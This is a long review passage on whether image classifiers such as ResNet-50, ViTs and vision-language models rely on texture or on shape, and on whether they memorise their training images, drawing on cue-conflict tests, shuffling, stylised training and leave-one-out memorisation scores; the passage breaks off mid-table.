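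This reverses the earlier finding, but the matching may not be the reason. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the shuffle with a smooth distortion, which bends small contours but doesn't cut them. In a pilot comparison that used one fixed strength of each alteration and no index, four of the five CNNs already lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with blur and 72% with distortion. Gaussian blur also weakens fine contours, so some of that loss may come from losing shape information. The index, meanwhile, uses up to 512 dimensions fitted to only 800 images, so it can separate the categories partly by fitting peculiarities of those photographs.

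Jiang and colleagues state that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, images and measurements they chose. The opposite conclusion also depends on such choices. Both experiments show that ordinary CNNs lose accuracy when images lack either texture or intact shape, but they do not settle which matters more.

### Why BagNets succeed where shuffling fails

The shuffling result seems to contradict the success of BagNets, which use separate 33-pixel patches. ResNet50-standard keeps only 28% of its accuracy in the 6 × 6 shuffle, even though the tiles are slightly larger than those patches.

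The results differ partly because they concern different networks and different properties. A BagNet is trained only on small patches, so its success shows that they contain enough information for a network that has learned to use them. A ResNet-50 is trained on intact photographs and may rely on features wider than 37 pixels even if smaller ones would have been enough. ResNet50-standard kept 83% of its accuracy with 75-pixel tiles, which suggests that many of its features are parts of intermediate size, such as a face or a wheel.

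A shuffled image also contains far fewer intact patches than an ordinary one. A BagNet's patches overlap, so an eye that lies across the border of one patch will be complete in another. A shuffle cuts the image once, and whatever lies on a cut is broken. Along one side of a 224-pixel image, a 33-pixel patch can start at 192 positions, but it fits inside a single 37-pixel tile at only five positions per tile, or 30 in total. In two dimensions the share of intact patches is

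(30 / 192)² ≈ 2.4%

Nearly all the patches a BagNet took from a shuffled image would therefore have a cut running through them. Even a feature 20 pixels wide would stay intact only about a quarter of the time. So shuffled tiles are a much harder test than ordinary photographs for a BagNet too.

The cuts also create straight edges that are not in the original photograph. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by copying the two-pixel-wide borders between shuffled tiles onto the unshuffled image. With an 8 × 8 grid, ResNet50-standard kept 54% of its accuracy with the borders alone and 7% with the full shuffle. With a 4 × 4 grid, it kept 81% and 55%. The edges may therefore account for close to half of the loss, although they also interrupt some contours. They explain little of the loss for ConvNeXtV2 with the 8 × 8 grid, where it kept 91% with the borders and 35% with the shuffle.

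VGG-16's modest loss on Brendel and Bethge's jumbled textures, which have no straight cuts, supports the same conclusion, although VGG-16 is a different network and was scored more leniently. The scoring rule also affects the result for ResNet50-standard, which keeps 28% of its accuracy in the 6 × 6 shuffle with the 50% threshold, but 36% if the most probable of the 16 categories counts as the answer without it.

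### Showing one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues built a test of sufficiency called REFINED-BIAS, in which each image presents either a shape or a texture rather than a conflict between the two. The test uses ten ImageNet categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000.

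In this test, a texture is a pattern that repeats in patches of different sizes, and a shape is a structure that doesn't repeat. Shape includes local parts as well as the outline. For example, an iPod and a comic book have similar rectangular outlines but different parts.

People found the images much clearer than those in the cue-conflict test. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, rose from 0.73 to 0.98 for shape and from 0.29 to 0.80 for texture. ImageNet-trained CNNs also did better, picking the right category out of all 1,000 for 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images.

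The score uses the rank r of the correct category in the network's full list of 1,000:

sensitivity = average of 1/r

A correct category scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Kim and colleagues calculate this sensitivity separately for shape and texture, so a network can score high or low on both. They also report shape preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity.

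By this measure, a standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. The two figures are compatible because the new test doesn't set shape against texture. The classifier with 3 points for texture and 2 for shape would put the right category first in both kinds of image, so its texture preference would be 0.5 in the new test, even though it would choose texture in every cue-conflict image.

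The new test also changes comparisons between networks. Kim and colleagues examined 32 versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. In the cue-conflict test, training on images altered to fool the network produced the largest shift towards shape. REFINED-BIAS showed no significant shift for networks trained this way, and they had not become more sensitive to shape or texture. Training on blended or partly masked images increased sensitivity to both.

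The relation between cue preference and accuracy also differed between the two tests. In the cue-conflict test, higher ImageNet accuracy went with a preference for texture among the ResNet-50s, but with a preference for shape among networks of different designs. On the new images, higher accuracy went with a preference for shape in both groups. Among the ResNet-50s, accuracy also rose with sensitivity to each cue, which suggests that using both cues helps.

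Kim and colleagues partly validate their test by showing that it gives the results they expected from each kind of training. This is somewhat circular, since those expectations could be wrong. The shape and texture scores also come from different categories, so a difference between them may reflect how hard clocks are to recognise compared with strawberries. Kim and colleagues note that texture images may still give some impression of shape. And because the test counts local parts as shape, a high shape score doesn't show that a network uses the overall arrangement of an object's parts.

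### Is convolution the cause?

*CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026), a position paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, defends the texture claim and adds that the bias comes from the design of CNNs. Kayyam calls for new network designs and works at BrainChip, which makes brain-inspired computer chips, so there may be a commercial interest in that conclusion. That possible interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to dismiss the data.

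Kayyam objects that the background texture distorts the cue-conflict test, and that Burgert and colleagues remove neither cue fully. The alternative is a very simple experiment with images of 28 × 28 pixels. In the training images, every square contains a grating of stripes and every circle contains dots, so either cue is enough to tell the two categories apart. The objects vary in size and position. Kayyam trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 such images, ten times for each condition, and tested them on four kinds of image:

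- Both cues agree, as in training.
- The pairing is reversed, with dotted squares and striped circles.
- Texture fills the whole image, so no shape is visible.
- The shape is visible but its texture is neutral.

Every network was almost perfect when shape and texture agreed. When the pairing was reversed, the networks followed texture, and they did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The tests of preference and sufficiency therefore gave the same result, and since there were only two cues, removing one also tested reliance on it. The experiment is good evidence that small networks can learn to classify by texture even when shape would solve the task perfectly.

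The argument that architecture causes the bias is much weaker. Kayyam argues that small filters favour local patterns and that pooling, which shrinks the grids inside a CNN, discards the positions needed for global shape. But two of the networks in the experiment had no such stack of filters and also relied on texture, so convolution can't be necessary for the bias. One was a ViT, and the other was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer, so the design gives no special role to neighbouring pixels. Kayyam writes in the slides that any texture reliance in the multilayer perceptron "must emerge from data alone".

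The networks shared a task, and texture may have been easier to learn in that task. Stripes or dots fill the whole object, whereas a circle covers 79% of the square that encloses it, so the two shapes differ only near the corners, by a few dozen pixels in a small object. Comparing designs fairly would require shape and texture cues that are equally easy to learn.

Other evidence counts against architecture being the only cause of texture bias. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that CNNs trained on images whose shape and texture indicate different classes learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of image. Models trained on aerial photographs relied more on texture, and models trained on medical images relied more on colour, than those trained on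 everyday photographs.

A network's design can still influence the balance between cues. Kayyam also tested a sparse CNN, which restricts how many units are active, and it used shape more than the ordinary CNN did. The improvement did not carry over to textured versions of MNIST and FashionMNIST, two standard collections of small images of digits and clothes. The sparse CNN's greater use of shape does not show that convolution created the original bias.

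### Global shape

Kayyam disagrees with Burgert and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that ordinary CNNs make weak use of global shape, but they disagree about whether local shape or texture dominates. In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam attributes most evidence for a shape bias to local fragments of objects, not to their overall structure. Burgert and colleagues find that local shape matters most.

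The shuffled photographs are poor evidence about the ability to use global shape. When the 3 × 3 shuffle disrupted global shape, people kept 96.5% of their accuracy and ResNet50-standard kept only 83.2%. If the loss of accuracy measured reliance on global shape, people would seem to rely on it less than the network does. More likely, people could still recognise the objects because a 75-pixel tile often contains a whole head or wheel. A test of whether someone can use global shape has to make the local parts uninformative.

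Doshi and colleagues did this with visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. An image-generating network produced the pairs by refining both pictures at once while keeping the pieces identical. The 72 pairs showed nine kinds of animal in a plain painted style.

A pair counts as solved only if the network identifies both animals. A classifier that completely ignored the arrangement of the pieces would give both pictures the same answer and solve no pairs. Random guessing among nine animals would solve 1 in 81 pairs, or about 1.2%.

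ResNet-50 solved 16.7%, or 12 of the 72 pairs. The three BagNets solved between 1.4% and 5.5%, although the best of them has a top-1 accuracy of 61% on ImageNet. Their patches could cross the borders between pieces, so their low scores suggest that clues at the borders are not enough to identify the answer. ResNet-50 must therefore have used some longer-range structure, but not enough to solve most pairs.

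The painted style is unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, which may have lowered the scores. But Doshi and colleagues also compared ResNet-50's internal responses to different pictures. In every layer, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar responses than two wolves made from different pieces. If ResNet-50 mainly sorted the pictures by animal, its last layers should have shown the opposite, as they did in a large network trained on images and text.

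A higher shape bias also does not guarantee better use of global shape. Training on images with misleading textures increased the shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across all 86 networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other.

ImageNet accuracy is an even poorer guide. A ViT trained on labelled images solved 23.6% of the anagrams, while SigLIP, a ViT of the same size trained to match images with text, solved 77.8%, although their top-1 accuracies on ImageNet were similar, at 76.4% and 75.0% respectively.

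## What makes a classifier favour texture, and do newer models still do it?

The ViT and SigLIP differ mainly in their training, and training could also explain much of the preference for texture. Researchers have looked for the cause in the images, the training procedure and the network's design. Most used the cue-conflict test, so the flaws of its score apply here too. The separate counts of shape and texture answers are worth checking where they exist.

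### Training on stylised photographs

Since small patches are enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, an ordinary CNN may favour texture because its training never requires anything else. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by changing the training images to Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph has the texture of a painting. They picked each painting at random from a collection of 79,434, so its texture had no connection with the photograph's category. One lemur might be drawn in thick brushstrokes and the next in pencil hatching.

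The style transfer behind the cue-conflict images adjusts each picture's pixels step by step, which would take far too long for over a million photographs. Stylized-ImageNet uses a faster method called AdaIN. A network first turns the photograph and the painting into grids of filter responses. AdaIN then shifts and stretches each filter's responses x to the photograph, so that they have the mean μ and spread σ of the same filter's responses y to the painting:

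x′ = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Suppose the responses of a filter for fine stripes have a mean of 2 and a spread of 1 on the photograph, but a mean of 5 and a spread of 3 on the painting. A response of 4 then becomes 3 × (4 − 2) / 1 + 5 = 11. The filter still responds most strongly in the same places, so most contours survive, but the mean and spread of its responses now match the painting's. A second network turns the altered grids back into an image. The training and test images came from different methods, so the classifier couldn't do well on the test just by learning the quirks of one method.

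Training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Stylising had removed much of the information in small patches that helps identify an object. A BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised ones. The full ResNet-50 fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Stylized-ImageNet does less to make a network combine information over long distances than Geirhos and colleagues conclude. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches still reached 48.9% on this dataset, when guessing would give 0.5%, so many small regions remained informative, presumably because they contained eyes, beaks and other local shapes. A network can therefore get a high shape bias from this training without using global shape much, which fits the finding that the training hardly improves scores on the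 anagrams.

The network trained only on stylised images also did worse on ordinary photographs, with a top-1 accuracy of 60.2% on ImageNet compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A network trained on both stylised images and ordinary photographs, then briefly on ordinary photographs alone, reached 76.7%, slightly above the standard network.

### Crops, colours and noise

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for causes in more ordinary parts of training. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer, and found that CNNs learn shape at least as easily as texture.

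Their best-balanced images were Navon figures, large letters built from small copies of another letter, such as an H made of little S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. Since both are letters, neither cue is easier in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large one.

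Kayyam's small networks, by contrast, relied on texture, but they could use either cue. In the Navon experiment, the labels made one cue useless. A CNN may be able to learn shape and still rely on texture when texture is enough.

Random cropping, a standard part of training, makes shape a less dependable cue. Training programs usually take a random crop covering 8% to 100% of each photograph's area and enlarge it to full size. A small crop of a cat may contain only fur, yet the label is still "cat". When Hermann and colleagues used central crops instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tested, including from 19.5% to 28.4% in ResNet-50 and from 11.2% to 15.8% in VGG-16. However, ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

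They also altered the look of half the training images. With random crops, ResNet-50's shape bias was 19.5%. Blur raised it to 25.2%, colour distortion to 25.8% and random noise to 30.7%. Rotating images by 90, 180 or 270 degrees had no effect. The next table shows the effect of adding one change after another. "Shape answers" and "texture answers" are shares of all the conflict images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet top-1 |
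|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations to 75% of images, not 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

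Shape answers more than tripled, so fewer texture answers alone can't explain the rise in shape bias. Accuracy on human-drawn sketches also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues later found similar effects with REFINED-BIAS. Preference shifted significantly towards shape when training blended or masked images, distorted texture or used conflicting cues. These effects therefore don't depend on the cue-conflict images alone.

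The training objective, or the task a network is trained to perform, had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues compared networks trained on labels with networks trained on tasks that need no labels, then gave each a classifier trained on ImageNet. One of the label-free tasks was to detect how far a photograph had been rotated. Texture should help little with this, because fur, for example, looks much the same either way up. The ResNet-50 trained on this task had a shape bias of 32.3%, against 21.9% for one trained on labels.

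SimCLR, a popular method that trains a network to respond similarly to differently altered copies of an image, reached a shape bias of 37.0%. Its alterations include blur and colour distortion. When Hermann and colleagues used the same alterations in ordinary training with labels, shape bias was 40.4%, so the alterations seem to have mattered more than SimCLR's training task.

### Filters, pooling and attention

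To test whether convolution causes texture bias, Hermann and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a version that replaced every convolutional layer with attention. Shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. This is good evidence that fixed filters do not cause the bias. It is weaker evidence about whether CNNs' use of small neighbourhoods causes it, because the attention in this network also covered only small neighbourhoods, unlike the attention in a ViT. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%, so design makes some difference, but imitating the brain did not reliably increase shape bias.

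CNNs seem to lose some information about shape in their last layers. Hermann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the shape or texture of conflict images from the internal responses of networks that favour texture. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the classifiers identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9% just before the last pooling step, which averages each filter's responses over the whole image. Guessing would give 6.25%. Accuracy for shape fell after that pooling step, but it also fell in AlexNet's later layers, which do no pooling. Pooling may therefore be only one of the steps that discard shape information.

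In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) changed the max pooling in an already trained ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50. Max pooling keeps the largest value in a small window. They set its dilation to 2, so that a 3 × 3 window reads every second position and spans 5 × 5. This widens the receptive field without adding weights. They then retrained only the last layer on each of six small datasets.

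Accuracy rose by 1.7 percentage points on traffic signs and 0.5 on silhouettes. It fell by 0.9 on sketches, 1.6 on anime faces, 3.7 on textures and 12.8 on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues conclude that wider pooling induces a shape bias, but they inferred this from accuracy and did not measure which cue the network used. The loss on sketches counts against their conclusion, since sketches contain almost only shape. The network's later filters were trained with ordinary pooling, so the change may simply have disrupted them, and almost any disruption would make it harder to tell about 120 similar dog breeds apart.

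A network whose convolutional filters had a dilation of 3 from the start of its ImageNet training showed a more consistent pattern. It gained 3.1 points on sketches and 2.1 on silhouettes, but lost 26.5 on dog breeds. At least in this network, wider filters seem to capture larger structure but lose fine detail.

A wide view isn't enough either. On REFINED-BIAS, Kim and colleagues found that Swin and CMT, two transformers that build up from small regions to large ones, were more sensitive to shape than the plain ViT, which has a wider view. They suggest that a network needs good local features before it can assemble a shape.

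A network's design may also affect how it represents texture itself. de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues (2026), in *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models*, compared VGG-19 with three transformers and 51 people. They made three synthetic versions of each of 5,640 texture photographs. One used the Gram-matrix method of Gatys and colleagues, one used an older method that gives realistic greyscale textures, and one consisted of simple patterns of black and white squares.

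For each network, they tested whether photographs with similar responses also had synthetic versions with similar responses. They took each image's nearest neighbour in one set, found its rank r among the neighbours in the other set, and calculated

Δ = (2 / N) × average r

where N is the number of images. If the nearest neighbour is the same in both sets, r is 1 and Δ is close to 0. If the sets are unrelated, the average rank is about N/2 and Δ is about 1. The similarity of the two sets is 1 − Δ.

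In the transformers, the photographs and both realistic synthetic versions had similarities to one another of around 0.9 or more. In VGG-19, no two kinds of texture had a similarity much above 0.1. People saw three greyscale textures for 200 milliseconds and picked the odd one out. They often confused the realistic kinds but easily spotted the black and white squares. Their accuracy correlated significantly with the similarities from all three transformers, but not with those from VGG-19.

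de Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture may be the main reason for the difference. Their comparison can't establish this. It includes only one CNN, and the networks had different training data, as CLIP learned from captioned images and DINOv2, another of the transformers, from a separate collection of 142 million images. The correlation with people rests on six pairs of texture types. The main text also mentions averaging responses over all positions only for the transformers. If VGG-19's responses kept their positions, then moving a pattern around, as texture synthesis does, would lower its similarities for that reason alone. And a network that represents textures much as people do need not classify objects by texture, so the result doesn't bear directly on shape bias.

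### Transformers, captions and generated images

Later networks generally show a stronger shape bias on the cue-conflict test than the CNNs of 2012 to 2015. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings that ViTs have a stronger shape bias than CNNs, and that training with captions increases it further in ViTs but not in CNNs. A large CLIP transformer has a shape bias of about 60%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for humans.

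Results on REFINED-BIAS are similar for newer transformers. Kim and colleagues attached linear classifiers to three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and to versions of DINOv2, and all of these networks significantly preferred shape. On the cue-conflict images, however, only one of the three OpenCLIP networks had a preference significantly different from an even split. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so a network can evidently learn to prefer shape without language.

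Captions may still help networks rely more on shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that language-guided training shifted networks markedly towards shape on a cue-conflict version of TinyImageNet, a reduced form of ImageNet. These images differ from the ones Geirhos and colleagues made, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

Generative classifiers reached human levels of shape bias in tests by Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, and according to Gavrikov and colleagues they were the only models known to do so in 2024. They use a network trained to produce images from text, and choose the category whose description best accounts for the picture. Their shape bias may arise because producing a whole cat requires the right shape as well as fur, but these networks also differ from ordinary classifiers in their data and size.

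*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) examines networks that learn both to classify images and to model what images look like. A setting called α controls the balance between the two, and shape bias on the original cue-conflict images varied with α. The networks can also adjust an image to make it more probable under their own model. These adjustments strengthened texture when α was small and shape when it was larger. The training objective can therefore affect shape bias more than the comparison of SimCLR with ordinary training suggests.

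### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model connects an image network, often CLIP's, to a language model so that people can ask questions about a picture. Gavrikov and colleagues tested more than twenty such models from 2023 and early 2024 on the original cue-conflict images. In one task, the model chose among the 16 categories, listed as options A to P. In the other, it wrote a short description, which a separate program matched to a category.

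The average shape bias was 61.6% with the list and 63.9% with descriptions. With the list, a version of InstructBLIP scored highest at 73.8%, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision scored 64.1% and OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 47.9%. GPT-4V refused to answer about 10% of the questions, but refusals don't count towards the score. Gemini named either the shape or the texture in 82.3% of images, so it gave the shape answer for about 53% of all images and the texture answer for about 30%. ResNet-50 favoured texture instead in the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, giving the shape answer for 11.7% of images and the texture answer for 48.4%.

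The wording of the question can change a model's shape bias. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68.3% with a neutral question. Gavrikov and colleagues also asked it to identify the "primary shape" or "primary texture", and had another language model search for more effective wordings. Across these wordings, the shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%, while the model named either the shape or the texture about as often as before. The search used the same images as the final test, so the wordings it found may not work as well on new images.

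The models were easier to steer towards texture than further towards shape. Steering also had a limited effect on people in the original experiment, who still showed a shape bias of about 70% when told to ignore shape.

Steering works because the image network passes on information about both cues. The language model then seems to discard most of the information about one of them. In the three models that could be examined more closely, a single option received nearly all the probability. For one of them, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases. The shape bias of a complete model ranged from 9.5 percentage points below that of its image network to 7.4 points above it, and a larger language model did not consistently increase shape bias.

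These models have since been replaced several times, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. *BareBones* (2026) tests more recent proprietary and open models, but it removes all colour and surface content from the images instead of swapping one texture for another. It therefore tests whether shape alone is enough to classify an image, and a model can fail because the images are unfamiliar. This means its results can't be converted into a shape bias or compared with the 64.1% for Gemini.

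## Do classifiers memorise the images they were trained on?

In popular criticism of image classifiers, "memorised" can mean three things. A network might store individual training images, or enough of each to recognise it again. It might fit labels that follow no rule, such as "strawberry" mistakenly given to a photograph of a cat. Or it might learn a pattern that recurs across the dataset, such as the fur in thousands of photographs of tabby cats.

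The network has memorised the mislabelled cat in the narrow sense, because it would label the cat differently if that image were left out of training. It could not learn to label this cat "strawberry" from any other image. Learning the fur pattern is not memorisation in this sense, because the network would learn almost the same pattern if any one tabby were left out.

### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a network can memorise. They gave every training image a random label and kept these labels the same throughout training. One cat might be labelled "truck" and the next "frog", so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. They used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten categories. The table shows results for two versions of Inception,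 a CNN design, trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

| Training images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.5% | 59.8% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.2% | 0.1% |

The networks learned nearly all the random labels they were trained on, including over a million for ImageNet, but their test accuracy was no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, they fitted random labels even when the images were pure noise. The usual countermeasures are dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. With both, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels.

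Zhang and colleagues also proved that a small network has room for this much memorisation. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can give any labels to n different images of d pixel values each. First, it uses d weights to turn each image into a single number x, chosen so that no two images get the same number. This puts the images in order along a line. Hidden unit j then computes

max(x − bⱼ, 0)

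with the threshold bⱼ just below the number for image j, so the unit outputs zero for every earlier image. One can now set the output weights in order. The first gives image 1 the right answer, the second corrects image 2 without affecting image 1, and so on to the end. For ImageNet at 224 pixels, this takes about 2.7 million weights, and the VGG networks have at least 133 million. The proof shows only that suitable weights exist. The experiment shows that gradient descent can find weights that do nearly the same job.

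*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out how these two results rule out one simple explanation of why networks generalise. The explanation is that training only ever reaches simple functions, even though a network can represent a huge range of them. If so, the same training should have failed on random labels. Neither result shows that networks memorise when the labels are real.

### Learning from real labels

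Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, compared how networks learn real data and noise. They trained a small network for one pass through the MNIST digits, 100 times from different starting points. The network got many digits right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When the images were random noise instead, they differed in difficulty only about as much as chance would produce. If a network stored each real image separately, there would be little reason for some to be consistently easier. The easy ones probably share patterns with many others.

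They also replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on unseen images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as the network fitted the wrong ones. The network therefore learned general patterns before exceptions. Dropout slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data. These experiments used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are much simpler than ImageNet.

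Another of their arguments looks weaker now. Arpit and colleagues found that larger training sets needed more passes, and that the increase was much steeper for noise than for real data. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found the opposite trend with CNNs on CIFAR-10, even for random labels. The number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed

t = a + b/n

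where n is the number of training images. With a constant batch size, a was 10.3 for true labels and 34.7 for random ones, while b was about 75,000 for both. Random labels would thus take about 59 passes with 3,125 images, but only 36 with 50,000. Since b hardly depended on the task, the decline may just reflect a fixed start-up cost spread over more images. Either way, a change in training time with the size of the dataset is poor evidence of whether a network memorises.

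Attri and Guth's other experiment is more informative. They trained 20 networks with different starting weights on the true labels, and 20 more on one set of random labels. The networks trained on true labels gave similar answers for unseen images. Those trained on random labels agreed on the training images but disagreed on new ones, with growing confidence. They would have agreed on new images too if they had all copied the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity. Memorising the labels therefore left each network with its own arbitrary answers for other images. Regularities in the data would explain why the networks trained on true labels agreed, and might also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another trained on separate images.

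### Leaving one image out

In 2019, Vitaly Feldman proposed a measure that applies to real labels. For training image i, it is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

The probabilities refer to repeated training runs, which differ in their random starting weights and other chance factors. Suppose networks classify a typical tabby correctly in 98% of runs with its photograph in the training set and 96% without it. Its score is 0.98 − 0.96 = 0.02, because the other cats were enough to learn from. For a hairless cat in a knitted costume, the figures might be 95% and 20%, giving a score of 0.75, so the networks mostly had to memorise this image.

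Calculating this directly would mean retraining the network many times for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 ResNet-50s, each on a random 70% of the images. Each image was therefore in the training sets of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, so they could score every image by comparing these two groups, using the same 2,000 networks throughout. The scores are probably a little too high for networks trained on all of ImageNet, because these networks had fewer similar images to learn from.

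About 32% of the images (roughly 410,000) had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. High-scoring images were often unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled, while low-scoring ones were much more typical. Training without the high-scoring images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number were removed at random. So the memorised images were more useful than average, but a standard ResNet-50 scores about 76%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on them.

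Memorising an image of something rare can help a classifier recognise new images of it. Feldman and Zhang found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 2.9% of the test images, and for most of those, only one training image had such a large effect. Effects above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session, so test accuracy slightly overstates how well the network handles new scenes. But more than 80% of the effects were below 40 points, and most of those pairs were separate photographs of similar-looking things. In such cases, it is hard to distinguish memorising one example from learning a very rare pattern.

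*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score measures generalisation rather than memorisation. Trained networks classify nearly all their training images correctly, so the first probability is usually close to 1, and the score mostly reflects whether a network can classify an image it wasn't trained on. The paper instead measured how accurately a network could predict random labels for the images, and found no correlation with Feldman's scores on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. The typical tabby's score of 0.02 shows that the network didn't need to memorise that photograph to classify it, but the network may still have stored some of the photograph's details. A high score is still good evidence that the network had to train on the image to classify it correctly.

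Studies of newer models also find that memorisation is concentrated in unusual or badly labelled images:

- *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that ViTs, like CNNs, have a small group of highly memorised images. On CIFAR-10, their scores were slightly lower than those of a ResNet-18, but the ViTs had already trained on other images, so their design may not be the reason.
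- *Captured by Captions* (2025) uses a different score, designed for CLIP. It averaged 0.586 for images with deliberately wrong captions and 0.440 for the others.
- In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), a ViT trained on ImageNet with some incorrect labels reached 68.7% accuracy on the validation images, compared with 77.2% without them. A network can evidently learn useful patterns even when it has some false labels to memorise.

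### A new ImageNet test set

Image classifiers do more than memorise their training images. If they didn't, they would have to guess on new images and would score about 0.1% on ImageNet, far below their ordinary test results. But researchers had used the same ImageNet validation images for years to choose between designs and settings, so they might have chosen networks that suited those particular images.

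To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2. They followed the original procedure closely and took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for a wide range of networks. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's from 56.5% to 44.0%.

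The size of the drop suggests overfitting to the old test images, but its pattern doesn't. The two accuracies followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

A network that was 10 points better on the old images was therefore about 11 points better on the new ones. If the progress had come from tuning to the old images, much of it should have disappeared. Recht and colleagues note that a loss affecting all networks equally would not show up in this comparison.

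Recht and colleagues thought accuracy had dropped because the new images were harder. For each candidate image, they had asked at least ten online workers whether it showed its category. In the main version of the new test set, workers had selected each image 73% of the time on average, close to the 71% for the original validation images. When Recht and colleagues used only the images that workers selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old test set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a statistical bias in how the new images had been matched to the old ones (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). After they corrected for it, an estimated 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Memorised test images can therefore explain little of the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet.

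### Regularities below the level of objects

New photographs from the same source also share regularities, such as typical backgrounds, camera settings and levels of detail. A network can use these to classify the new photographs well without memorising any image or learning much about objects. Jo and Bengio (2017) tested this in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* by changing the statistics of images while keeping the objects recognisable.

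They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine. One filter removed the finest waves, which blurs the image slightly. The other removed a random 10% of the waves, the same ones in every image. They trained each CNN on one version of CIFAR-10 (the original or either filtered version) and tested it on all three. The table shows the percentage of test images that a 200-layer ResNet got wrong.

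| Trained on | Original images | Fine waves removed | Random waves removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
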